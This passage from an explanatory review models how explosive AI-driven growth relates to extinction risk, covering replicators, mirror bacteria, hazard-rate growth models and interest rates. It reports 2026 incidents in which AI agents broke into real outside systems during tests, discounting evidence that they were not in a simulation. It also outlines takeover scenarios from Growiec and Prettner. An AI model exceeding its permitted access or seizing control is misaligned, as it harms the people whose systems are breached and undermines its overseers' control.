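Trammell uses the more extreme example of octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He treats this as a lower bound on the maximum rate for robots, because robots could divide the work among many specialized factories, whereas each octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself.

A 250,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, so each takes about 20 days. Real octopus populations don't grow like this, because most of the young starve or get eaten. If they all survived and weighed a kilogram each, then after three years the descendants of one octopus would weigh about three times as much as all life on Earth. The comparison is good evidence that matter can copy itself this quickly with plenty of food, but not of how long the food would last. Trammell recognizes this, and relies on Davidson and Hadshar's argument that robots could probably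 be multiplying roughly this fast before they ran into natural limits.

Energy gives one such limit. People use less than 1/5,000 as much energy as sunlight brings to Earth's surface, so their energy use could double about 12.3 times (log₂ 5,000) before matching that sunlight.

| Example | Doubling time | Time to grow 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Fruit flies | about 1 day | 12 days |
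| Octopuses | 20 days | 8 months |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 17 months |
| Robots, in Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate | 1 year | 12 years |
| Robots, at their recent rate | 6 years | 74 years |

Growth at each rate would have to stop after these times if it started from today's total energy use. Davidson and Hadshar count their 30 doublings from today's humanoid robots, which use almost none of that energy.

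Other resources might run out first. If output needed land in strict proportion, Erdil and Besiroglu's 67-fold limit would allow only about six doublings. Davidson and Hadshar think energy is more likely than materials to set the final limit, partly because the human body shows that something as capable as a humanoid robot can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. But they warn that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

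### Replicators that eat the biosphere

All these robots have owners who direct them to multiply. In *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book on molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler warned about replicators that nobody controls. He wrote that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People came to call this scenario "gray goo".

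Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made a first attempt to quantify the danger of ecophagy, in which self-replicating machines eat the environment. Freitas assumes that the replicators consist largely of carbon and take their carbon and energy from living things. Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to run them.

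All life on Earth weighs about 5 trillion tons, and 23% of that is carbon, enough for more than a trillion tons of replicators. Growing to that mass from the smallest plausible replicator takes about 109 doublings. If each doubling takes 100 seconds, Freitas's estimate of a practical minimum, the growth takes three hours. Freitas gets about two hours by assuming that unfinished copies can help with the work. At the pace of the fastest bacteria, the growth would take a day and a half, which fits Drexler's warning.

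The time needed to spread would slow this down. Freitas estimates that replicators carried by the wind from a single place would need about a month to reach the whole planet, or less if they started from many places. In the designs Freitas considered, a shortage of sulfur could make each replication take up to 41 times as long. Very slow replicators might not outpace the regrowth of plants. Freitas estimates that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter a year to do so.

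The tightest limit is waste heat. A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much heat as it receives, and it radiates more when it is warmer. With *T*ₑ as the average surface temperature in kelvins, Freitas's simplified planet can get rid of

2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*ₑ⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

of heat from replicators. The second number is the heat from sunlight. Freitas assumes that the last doubling produces 5 × 10²³ joules, so dividing this by the wattage gives the shortest time it can take at each temperature.

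| Warming | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months |
| 19°C | 4 months |
| 92°C, when water boils | about 2 weeks |

Replicators that worked too fast would give off enough heat to boil the organisms they feed on. The process would therefore take at least weeks instead of hours, unless somebody invents a far more efficient way to build things, which Freitas considers possible in theory but unlikely in such complicated machines.

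The 20-month figure is probably too long. Freitas takes an estimate of 100 million joules per kilogram of finished replicator and applies it to every kilogram of living matter, although the replicators would weigh less than a quarter as much. The resulting heat is about five times what Freitas says burning the entire biosphere would release. Replicators that got all their energy from their food could not release more heat than burning it would, so they could consume the biosphere in about four months with the same 4°C of warming. People would still have time to notice them, but much less time to respond.

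The heat limit applies to owned machines too. By Freitas's formula, extra heat equal to 5.5% of incoming sunlight would warm the planet by 4°C. Nuclear-powered machines would produce that much heat after about eight doublings of today's energy use, well before the twelve doublings that sunlight allows.

### Detecting replicators and stopping them

Freitas concludes that careful monitoring could detect every scenario in the paper early, because fast replicators would be hot and slow ones would leave time to find them by sampling soil, water and air. Freitas recommends constant infrared surveillance by satellite, research on defenses, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life out of nonbiological hardware.

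One of Freitas's examples shows how much this depends on preparation. Solar-powered replicators floating in the air could go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which existing instruments could detect, to blocking all of it in three and a half hours. Growth would then stop being exponential because new machines would only shade the old ones, but plants would already be in the dark. Freitas suggests better dust monitors could detect the replicators much earlier, and describes a fleet of defensive machines that could filter the atmosphere in about a day.

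People would have to build these defenses beforehand, using nanotechnology about as advanced as the replicators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes such countermeasures as feasible but says they would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The estimates of speed are more convincing than the assurance about safety, because they follow from physical quantities that anyone can check, while safety also depends on whether governments would prepare for a threat that doesn't yet exist.

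Freitas thought such replicators were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would require a long and deliberate effort. In 2004, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, by Drexler and fellow nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, went further and argued that useful nanotechnology does not need machines that operate independently. A factory could contain enormous numbers of tiny tools fixed in place, which would depend on prepared chemicals and outside power and could not work anywhere else. The factory could still make the parts for another factory, so productive capacity could grow exponentially without creating anything able to escape.

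Phoenix and Drexler thought gray goo would be difficult to build and that there was little reason to try, though they did not claim it was physically impossible. They worried more about weapons that don't replicate, which would be easier to make and more likely to attract funding. Their argument is a good reason to think ordinary manufacturing is unlikely to produce gray goo by accident. It is a weaker reason to think nobody would build it to cause damage, so they proposed banning anything that resembles a dangerous self-replicating machine.

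### Mirror bacteria

A biological version of the danger may be closer. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks, and builds proteins, for example, almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward making mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror-image bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror-image ones. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to stop them. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

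A mirror bacterium might grow slowly because much of the food that ordinary bacteria use would be in the wrong form for it. But its growth rate matters less than whether anything stops it from growing. If a single cell weighed a trillionth of a gram and its population doubled once a week, it would produce a million tons of bacteria in 80 weeks, given enough food and nothing to kill them. Whether real mirror bacteria could come close to this depends on how much usable food they would find and what would eat them, which is hard to test without making them.

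At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should create a living mirror cell, but disagreed about how much of the research leading up to one to restrict. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and some might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

Apart from research spending, mirror bacteria would add almost nothing to economic output before they did any harm. In growth models, an investment must earn enough to attract savings, but that condition is of little use in judging this risk because a few laboratories could create the danger without a large market. The formula for *T* doesn't help either, because it assumes a replicator that already exists and has begun to spread. The 38 scientists thought that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments. Whether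 anyone makes one, and whether it then escapes, depends on what governments and funders allow and how carefully laboratories work.

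## Growth models that include the risk of extinction

Mirror bacteria and escaped replicators could kill people without first causing any change in the economy, and standard growth models don't include such events. In the first version of their review, from 2020, Trammell and Korinek noted that economists had hardly studied the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the main reason was that existing models contain "no particularly obvious mechanism" by which automation could endanger anyone. In the models they reviewed, AI could slow growth only by reducing saving or by weakening the incentive to innovate. Neither is closely related to the usual worry that AI systems more capable than people will take control of the world and use it for their own purposes.

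### Adding a hazard rate

Economists who want to study the risk of extinction have to add it to their growth models. They usually do this with a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that humanity goes extinct, given that it has not done so yet. If the hazard rate stays at δ, the probability of surviving for *T* years is e^(−δ*T*). At 1% a year, humanity has a 67% chance of lasting 40 years. If the rate changes over time, economists add up the yearly rates to get the cumulative risk, which replaces δ*T* in the formula. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if this sum stays finite, so the hazard rate has to fall toward zero.

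The hazard rate might depend on how long people use a dangerous technology, how advanced technology is, how much people consume, or how much they spend on safety. The economist chooses the relationship, and that choice largely determines whether growth is dangerous in the model.

### The risk worth taking for ten times the consumption

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones asks what chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that makes them much richer. The answer depends on how much they value being alive. A typical US figure for the value of a life is around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this is $250,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumes.

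Suppose a new technology will either kill everyone immediately or permanently multiply everyone's consumption by ten. Let *c* be consumption, with today's level equal to 1, and let *u*(*c*) be the utility of living for a year at that level. Death has a utility of zero. People should take the gamble if (1 − δ) × *u*(10) is greater than *u*(1), so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − *u*(1) ÷ *u*(10).

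The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is *u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)), where *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility per unit of additional consumption. This value has to be 6 when *c* is 1.

With log utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Utility is *u*(*c*) = *k* + ln *c*, and marginal utility, *u*′(*c*), is 1 ÷ *c*. The value of a year of life is therefore *k* + ln *c*, so *k* is 6. Ten times the consumption gives a utility of 6 + 2.30 = 8.30, and the acceptable risk is 1 − 6 ÷ 8.30, or 28%.

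With a risk aversion of 2, the formula for utility is *u*(*c*) = *k* − 1 ÷ *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is 1 ÷ *c*². With today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is *k* − 1. That value is 6, so *k* is 7. Ten times today's consumption gives a utility of 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, and the acceptable risk is 1 − 6 ÷ 6.9, or 13%.

| | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility today | 6 | 6 |
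| Utility with ten times the consumption | 8.30 | 6.90 |
| Acceptable risk of extinction | 28% | 13% |
| Acceptable risk for unlimited consumption | Anything below 100% | 14% |

With a risk aversion of 2, utility can never exceed 7. A tenfold increase in consumption brings people most of the way to that limit, so infinite consumption would justify only slightly more risk. With log utility, which means a risk aversion of 1, there is no upper limit, so people should accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that many economists assume a risk aversion above 1.

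The acceptable risk of extinction also depends on how rich people already are. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a 26% risk for a tenfold gain, but someone who consumes twice as much as the average should accept only 6%. They can't each choose their own risk, because extinction would kill them both.

This example compares the gamble with a world in which consumption never rises. In Jones's fuller model, people who reject the technology still get 2% richer every year, so they have less to gain from accepting it. With a risk aversion of 2, the risk they would accept for unlimited consumption falls from 14% to 7%. They would accept a risk of 4.9% for growth of 10% a year.

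If the technology also halved the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. But the calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

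The result becomes less believable when Jones gives much more weight to the distant future. For unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk is then 3% if the death rate stays the same and 91% if it halves. The 91% figure is so high because fewer deaths with an unchanged birth rate would eventually produce a much larger population. Few people who care about future generations would accept a 91% chance of extinction, so this result is probably a reason to distrust the model in such cases.

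### When to stop

Jones also considers a technology that people can stop using. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed risk of extinction. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction.

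With a hazard rate of 1%, this ratio is 10. Today's value is 6, which is below the ratio, so people should start. With log utility, they should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the hazard rate is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below today's value, so they should never start.

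Doubling the hazard rate can change the best policy from 40 years of very fast growth to none, and Jones describes both rates as "completely made up". People can use the model to decide what to do about a risk of a given size, but not to estimate how large the risk is.

In 2016, Jones had already reached a similar conclusion about dangerous technologies in general. As people become richer, it may be best for them to slow growth or direct more research toward saving lives.

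### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that advanced AI will arrive and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

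The best amount to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main scenario, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP on safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the lives of people already alive.

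Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the remaining third it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Under the main scenario's other assumptions, for example, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending.

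The case for spending something is fairly strong, because it holds for most of the values Jones tried. The exact percentages are much less well supported, because Jones chose the range of risks, from 0% to 2%, and nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

### Whether faster growth could lower the total risk

In Jones's models, people can avoid the danger by rejecting the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the world may already be dangerous. If so, stopping technological development would leave people exposed to the existing risks forever.

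Suppose today's technology carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, and the world will become completely safe after another 50 years of progress. The chance of a catastrophe before then is 22%. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the chance would fall to 12%. If progress stopped, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point by imagining the world returned to its 1924 state. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again.

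This argument works only if the world eventually becomes safe. An earlier paper with the same title, Aschenbrenner (2020), suggested that risk may rise at first and later fall, because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad was not convinced, partly because this model ties risk to consumption instead of technology.

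The 2024 paper ties the hazard rate to technology directly:

δ = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β.

Here *A* is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and *x* is the fraction of *A* that they consume. They give up the rest by paying for safety measures or by banning dangerous kinds of production. The exponent β must be larger than both α and 1.

For example, let α be 1 and β be 2, and suppose technology improves 100-fold. If people consumed everything they could, the hazard rate would also rise 100-fold. If they consumed only 3% of it, they would still consume three times as much as before, and the hazard rate would fall by 91% (100 × 0.03² = 0.09). GDP could be very different depending on how they gave up the other 97%, because spending on safety equipment would count toward output, but goods never produced because of a ban would not.

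In this model, an ideal planner lets the risk rise while people are poor and brings it down once they are rich. Faster growth brings the safe period closer, and can do so even if the planner cares little about the distant future, as long as the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Real governments may not behave like this planner, and Jones's results suggest they already spend too little on reducing the risk from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can increase the total risk if policy is bad enough.

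They also warn that the result applies only when everything that affects safety speeds up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology can arrive sooner. Speeding up the technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI could easily be such a case if companies improved its capabilities faster than anyone learned to control it.

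The danger might also come from developing something new, such as the first test of a powerful system. Faster progress doesn't change the total risk from such tests if the risk of each one is the same at any pace, but it increases the total if hurrying makes each test riskier. Taking both kinds of danger into account, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version of the paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. This is a good argument against assuming that stagnation is safe, but it doesn't show that AI companies should move faster.

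*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to pauses in AI development. A developer that pauses remains exposed to the risk from its current system. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the developer can move through the later stages faster afterward and spend less time exposed to their risks. In one calculation, a pause lowers the total risk if it starts within about the first 13 months and raises it if it starts later. The calculation assumes that hurrying does not make each new step riskier, and it leaves out anything the developer might learn about safety during the pause.

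### Scenarios of doom and growth

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path to catastrophe into four steps: AI becomes able to do all valuable work better than people (*p*₁), it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), and its goals either conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃) or begin well and later go wrong in a way that nobody can correct (*p*₄). The probability of extinction or permanent loss of human control is then

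*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If each probability is 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations and decline to make a prediction.

They describe five ways that an AI in control could cause a disaster. It might not care about people at all, or its goals might leave out something people need, such as oxygen. It might value something that turns out to be deadly. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up unnoticed, or the AI might stop working after people came to depend on it. In the first case, the growth equations are the same as in the best possible future, except that another product, such as paperclips, replaces human consumption. Capital could grow just as fast in both, so no one could tell them apart by the growth rate of capital alone.

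Growiec and Prettner also argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. That claim is probably too strong. Output could rise 100-fold under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for bottlenecks even if people kept a tenth of all tasks, and those tasks could include the most important decisions.

Growiec and Prettner find the acceptable risk by comparing ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of up to 40% under AI. The second column of this table shows their results for AI growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%. The other columns follow from their formulas.

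| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if that value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

(The paper's text gives the middle result as 0.0028%, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

The acceptable risks in the second column are extremely low when risk aversion is above 1, mainly because of how the model values life. It assigns zero utility to consuming just enough to survive, and the results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With Jones's value of six years of consumption, the acceptable risk in the same model would be 8% or 16%. The low figures are therefore weak support for Growiec and Prettner's view that the world invests too little in AI safety, though that view may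 well be right.

The choice of the model's planner also depends on when extinction would happen. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 196 years away counts for about 0.3% as much as one today.

If the danger grows with consumption and nobody acts to reduce it, faster growth brings extinction sooner. In one version of the model, the hazard rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. If the constant of proportionality is 0.001, which looks plausible, humanity would last an average of 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more hopeful conclusion about fast growth because the planner in their model acts to reduce the danger.

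Growiec and Prettner count permanent loss of control as doom even if people survive. Most of the other models include only consumption and survival. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls such models indispensable but argues that they leave out much of what would make life good once machines could do people's work.

### When output shrinks but nobody dies

A few models predict that automation could reduce output without any catastrophe. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island where machines replace every worker. The workers lose their wages and can't buy anything, and the machines' owners already have all the fish and coconuts they want, so the machines stand idle even though they could produce far more than before.

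Imas illustrates the effect with an economy in which workers spend 90% of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20%. At first, workers receive 60% of all income, so people as a whole spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend 38 units regardless of their income. Total output is

38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

After automation, workers receive only 5% of income, and spending falls to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar of income. Lower prices raise the fixed part of spending to 40, but output still falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

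This simple version ignores investment. Normally, if owners saved more, interest rates would fall and businesses would borrow the money to build things. Output stays low only if interest rates can't fall far enough, or if businesses see nothing worth building.

Output can also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings from their wages pay for the economy's capital. As software lasts longer, programmers have less new work to do and wages fall, so people save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. Fear of a catastrophe could also discourage saving, which would tend to raise interest rates.

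Imas considers both outcomes unlikely. Automation would probably be gradual, people keep finding new things to want, and governments could give everyone a share of the income from capital. Even if output fell by half, the factories and the people would remain, and a better policy could bring the economy back. Extinction is irreversible, so a fall in GDP is a poor measure of how serious these two dangers are.

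### Growth potential as a sign of danger

Since these models don't estimate the hazard rate, people often judge the danger of AI by how much growth it could produce. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek observe that people reason this way whether or not they worry about AI. They call it a reasonable heuristic, because the power to transform the world tends to come with the power to damage it.

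AI that could do every job could also design weapons and break into computer systems. Jones likewise argues that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival if it can also raise living standards enormously.

Growth and extinction risk are also linked through human labor. If AI could grow the economy only by telling people what to do, people could "impoverish any robot overlords by going on strike", as Trammell and Korinek wrote in 2020. Machines that can build and improve other machines without human help would make much faster growth possible but would also remove this protection. The protection may be weak anyway, because billions of people would have to act together and an AI system that controlled weapons could threaten them.

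Many dangerous technologies, such as mirror bacteria, would probably add little to economic growth. Trammell and Korinek note that the cost of the Manhattan Project is a poor measure of the atomic bomb's importance. In Hanson's 1998 model, harm to outsiders can rule out steady explosive growth.

The heuristic can also fail in the other direction. The nanotechnology factories that Phoenix and Drexler proposed could support very rapid growth with little risk of escape, although people could still use them to make weapons.

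High growth potential is therefore a stronger reason to worry than low growth potential is to feel reassured. Forecasts of actual growth are even less useful for judging the risk, because actual growth also depends on what people want and what governments allow.

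## What economic statistics and interest rates can reveal

The models so far describe what would follow if machines could do most work, or if a technology carried a given risk of extinction. To find out whether such a change is close, some economists have looked for early signs in published statistics and market prices.

### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

In 2021 William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, asked whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", a point after which progress in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six signs he proposed:

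- Capital becomes a gross substitute for labor.
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital receives a rising share of income.
- The capital stock grows relative to output.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.
- More productivity growth escapes the standard accounts.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Trammell and Korinek report that updating his analysis to 2025 does not change this conclusion. Capital and labor are still complements in production, growth is not rising, and computing's share of capital is not rising rapidly. Capital's share of income has risen modestly at most, and other causes could easily explain any increase.

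The fourth sign, a rising ratio of capital to output, is doubtful even in theory. In the simplest model of full automation, *Y* = *AK*, the ratio is 1 ÷ *A*, so it falls as machines improve. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this sign out of its Takeoff Tracker because the ratio could move either way, and left out the first and last because they are hard to measure. The tracker includes the other three signs and measures such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12 US indicators. As of May 2026, the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no evidence of takeoff in seven of them, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two.

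| Indicator | Evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | None | Around its historical average |
| Growth in output per hour of work | None | No break from recent levels |
| Growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain | None | No break from recent levels |
| 10-year real interest rate | None | Elevated, but not decisively outside its historical range |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long rise continues |
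| Capital's share of spending on electronics, including suppliers | None | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest such share in any industry | None | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Computing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level in the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Long rise continues |
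| Growth in energy use | None | Around its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. The International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1% global growth for 2026 looks equally ordinary.

The two rows on capital's share "including suppliers" come closest to measuring self-replication. The lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. If this share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making machines with no paid labor at any stage, but it is not rising.

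The two strong ratings are less striking than they sound. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, then simulates where the series would probably be now if the trend had stopped in 2010. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong. A series can therefore earn a strong rating just by rising at its old pace, as both of these did. An indicator also has a 20% chance of showing at least mild evidence if nothing has changed since 2010. On average, two or three of the 12 indicators would do so by luck, and five actually did.

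### How late a change would appear

Measured growth is a weighted average of growth across industries, so a small industry can grow extremely fast without much effect on the total. Suppose an automated industry starts at 1% of output and doubles every year at constant prices, while everything else grows by 2% a year. Total output then grows by about 3% in the first year.

| Year | Automated industry's share at the start of the year | Growth in total output |
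|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 4% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 7% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 13% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 23% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 36% | 37.7% |

Growth in the second year is still below the 4.5% that the United States recorded in 1998. If the industry started at 0.1% of output instead, total growth would first stay below 2.5% for about three years. Falling prices would delay the signal further, because real GDP gives less weight to goods as they become cheaper.

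Something similar has happened in the job market. In the Stanford lab's sample of US payrolls, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while in the least exposed occupations it has grown by 2.0%. But this age group made up only 7.4% of the sample. For workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline among young workers is due to AI.

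The delay could be longer if AI speeds up research before it takes over ordinary work. Trammell and Korinek point out that this theory predicts almost no advance warning in the usual statistics before a nearly discontinuous change. The lack of visible effects today therefore neither refutes nor supports the theory, since growth would look equally ordinary whether or not an acceleration were coming.

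Today's ordinary economic figures are only weak evidence against explosive growth starting soon. As a rough illustration, suppose someone gives a 10% probability to explosive growth starting within five years. They think today's figures would be 90% likely if that were true and 98% likely if it were not. Seeing the figures should lower their probability from 10% to 9.3%.

A catastrophe might also come before any rise in growth, and AI systems have already caused disruption that output figures do not measure. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outside companies' computer systems during tests. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models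 had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic judged that they had recklessly discounted evidence that they were not. These incidents are far from a catastrophe, but they show that AI can cross boundaries its developers meant to enforce while growth stays near its average.

### Traces in investment and prices

Investment could show in advance that a transformation is coming. Companies have to pay for chips, power plants and factories before they can use them, and investors who expect enormous changes should already be acting on that belief. Spending on AI suggests that companies have high expectations, although they could be wrong. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites a study which argues that investment by the largest US technology companies implies forecasts of high GDP growth, though with a lot of uncertainty.

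Share prices are harder to interpret, for several reasons that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) give in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. The company that builds transformative AI might not be publicly traded, or a government might take its profits. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which makes profits in the distant future worth less today. And if AI killed everyone, shares would be worth nothing, so hopes of growth and fears of extinction push their prices in opposite directions.

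People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect either outcome.

Their equation is Hanson's supply of capital with the hazard rate added:

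*r* = *p* + δ + *ag*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *p* is the discount rate, δ is the yearly hazard of extinction, *a* is risk aversion and *g* is growth in consumption per person. The next table uses a discount rate of 1% and a risk aversion of 1.

| What people expect | Growth *g* | Hazard δ | Real interest rate *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0% | 31% |
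| High risk of extinction | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Fast growth without the risk | 12% | 0% | 13% |

The last two rows have the same interest rate, so a rate of 13% would not show whether investors expected a boom or feared for their lives.

The hazard in the third row is also extremely high, since it leaves humanity only a 5% chance of lasting 30 years. In Jones's main scenario for safety spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over a decade. That is about 0.1% a year, which would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate. A risk large enough to justify spending 15.8% of GDP on safety could therefore be very hard to detect in bond yields.

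### What a low interest rate rules out

The table assumes that people know what is coming. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in an online essay, which also estimates the effect of uncertainty. They start from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that implies about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. They assume that such AI would cause extinction in 15% of cases and growth of 30% a year in the rest. In their model, the 30-year real interest rate is 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with this forecast.

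An increase of three points may seem small for such an extreme forecast. It is small because the bond still pays out in the futures where nothing dramatic happens, and people there value the money as much as ever. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will be ten times as rich in 30 years, and that otherwise they will be as rich as they are now. With a risk aversion of 1, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times as rich. On average, a dollar in 30 years is then worth

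0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

as much as it would be without this prospect. The price of a 30-year bond falls by 45%, which adds ln(1 ÷ 0.55) ÷ 30, or 2.0 percentage points, to its yearly return. If people became infinitely rich, or if they all died, the 0.1 would become zero and the increase would be 2.3 points.

Suppose a bond matures in *T* years, and the chance of transformation or extinction before then is *P*. If nothing else about the future changes, that chance can raise the bond's yearly return by at most −ln(1 − *P*) ÷ *T*.

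| Chance before the bond matures | Largest increase, 10-year bond | Largest increase, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The limit also explains why the type of transformation hardly affects interest rates in Chow and colleagues' model. When they raise the share of cases that end in extinction from 0% to 100%, the 30-year rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

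At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors decisively rejected transformative AI within ten years and did not seem to think it very likely even within 30 to 50 years. They were right that investors as a group did not think it likely within a decade, because in their model a 50% chance by 2032 would have raised the 30-year rate by 6.5 percentage points. But even without transformative AI, the model predicted a rate 1.2 points too high. A 10% chance within 30 years would add at most 0.4 points, which is smaller than that error, so the rate could not show whether investors saw a 10% chance or none.

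### Rates since 2022

Real interest rates have risen since the start of the decade, but AI does not clearly explain the rise. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of the natural rate for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020.

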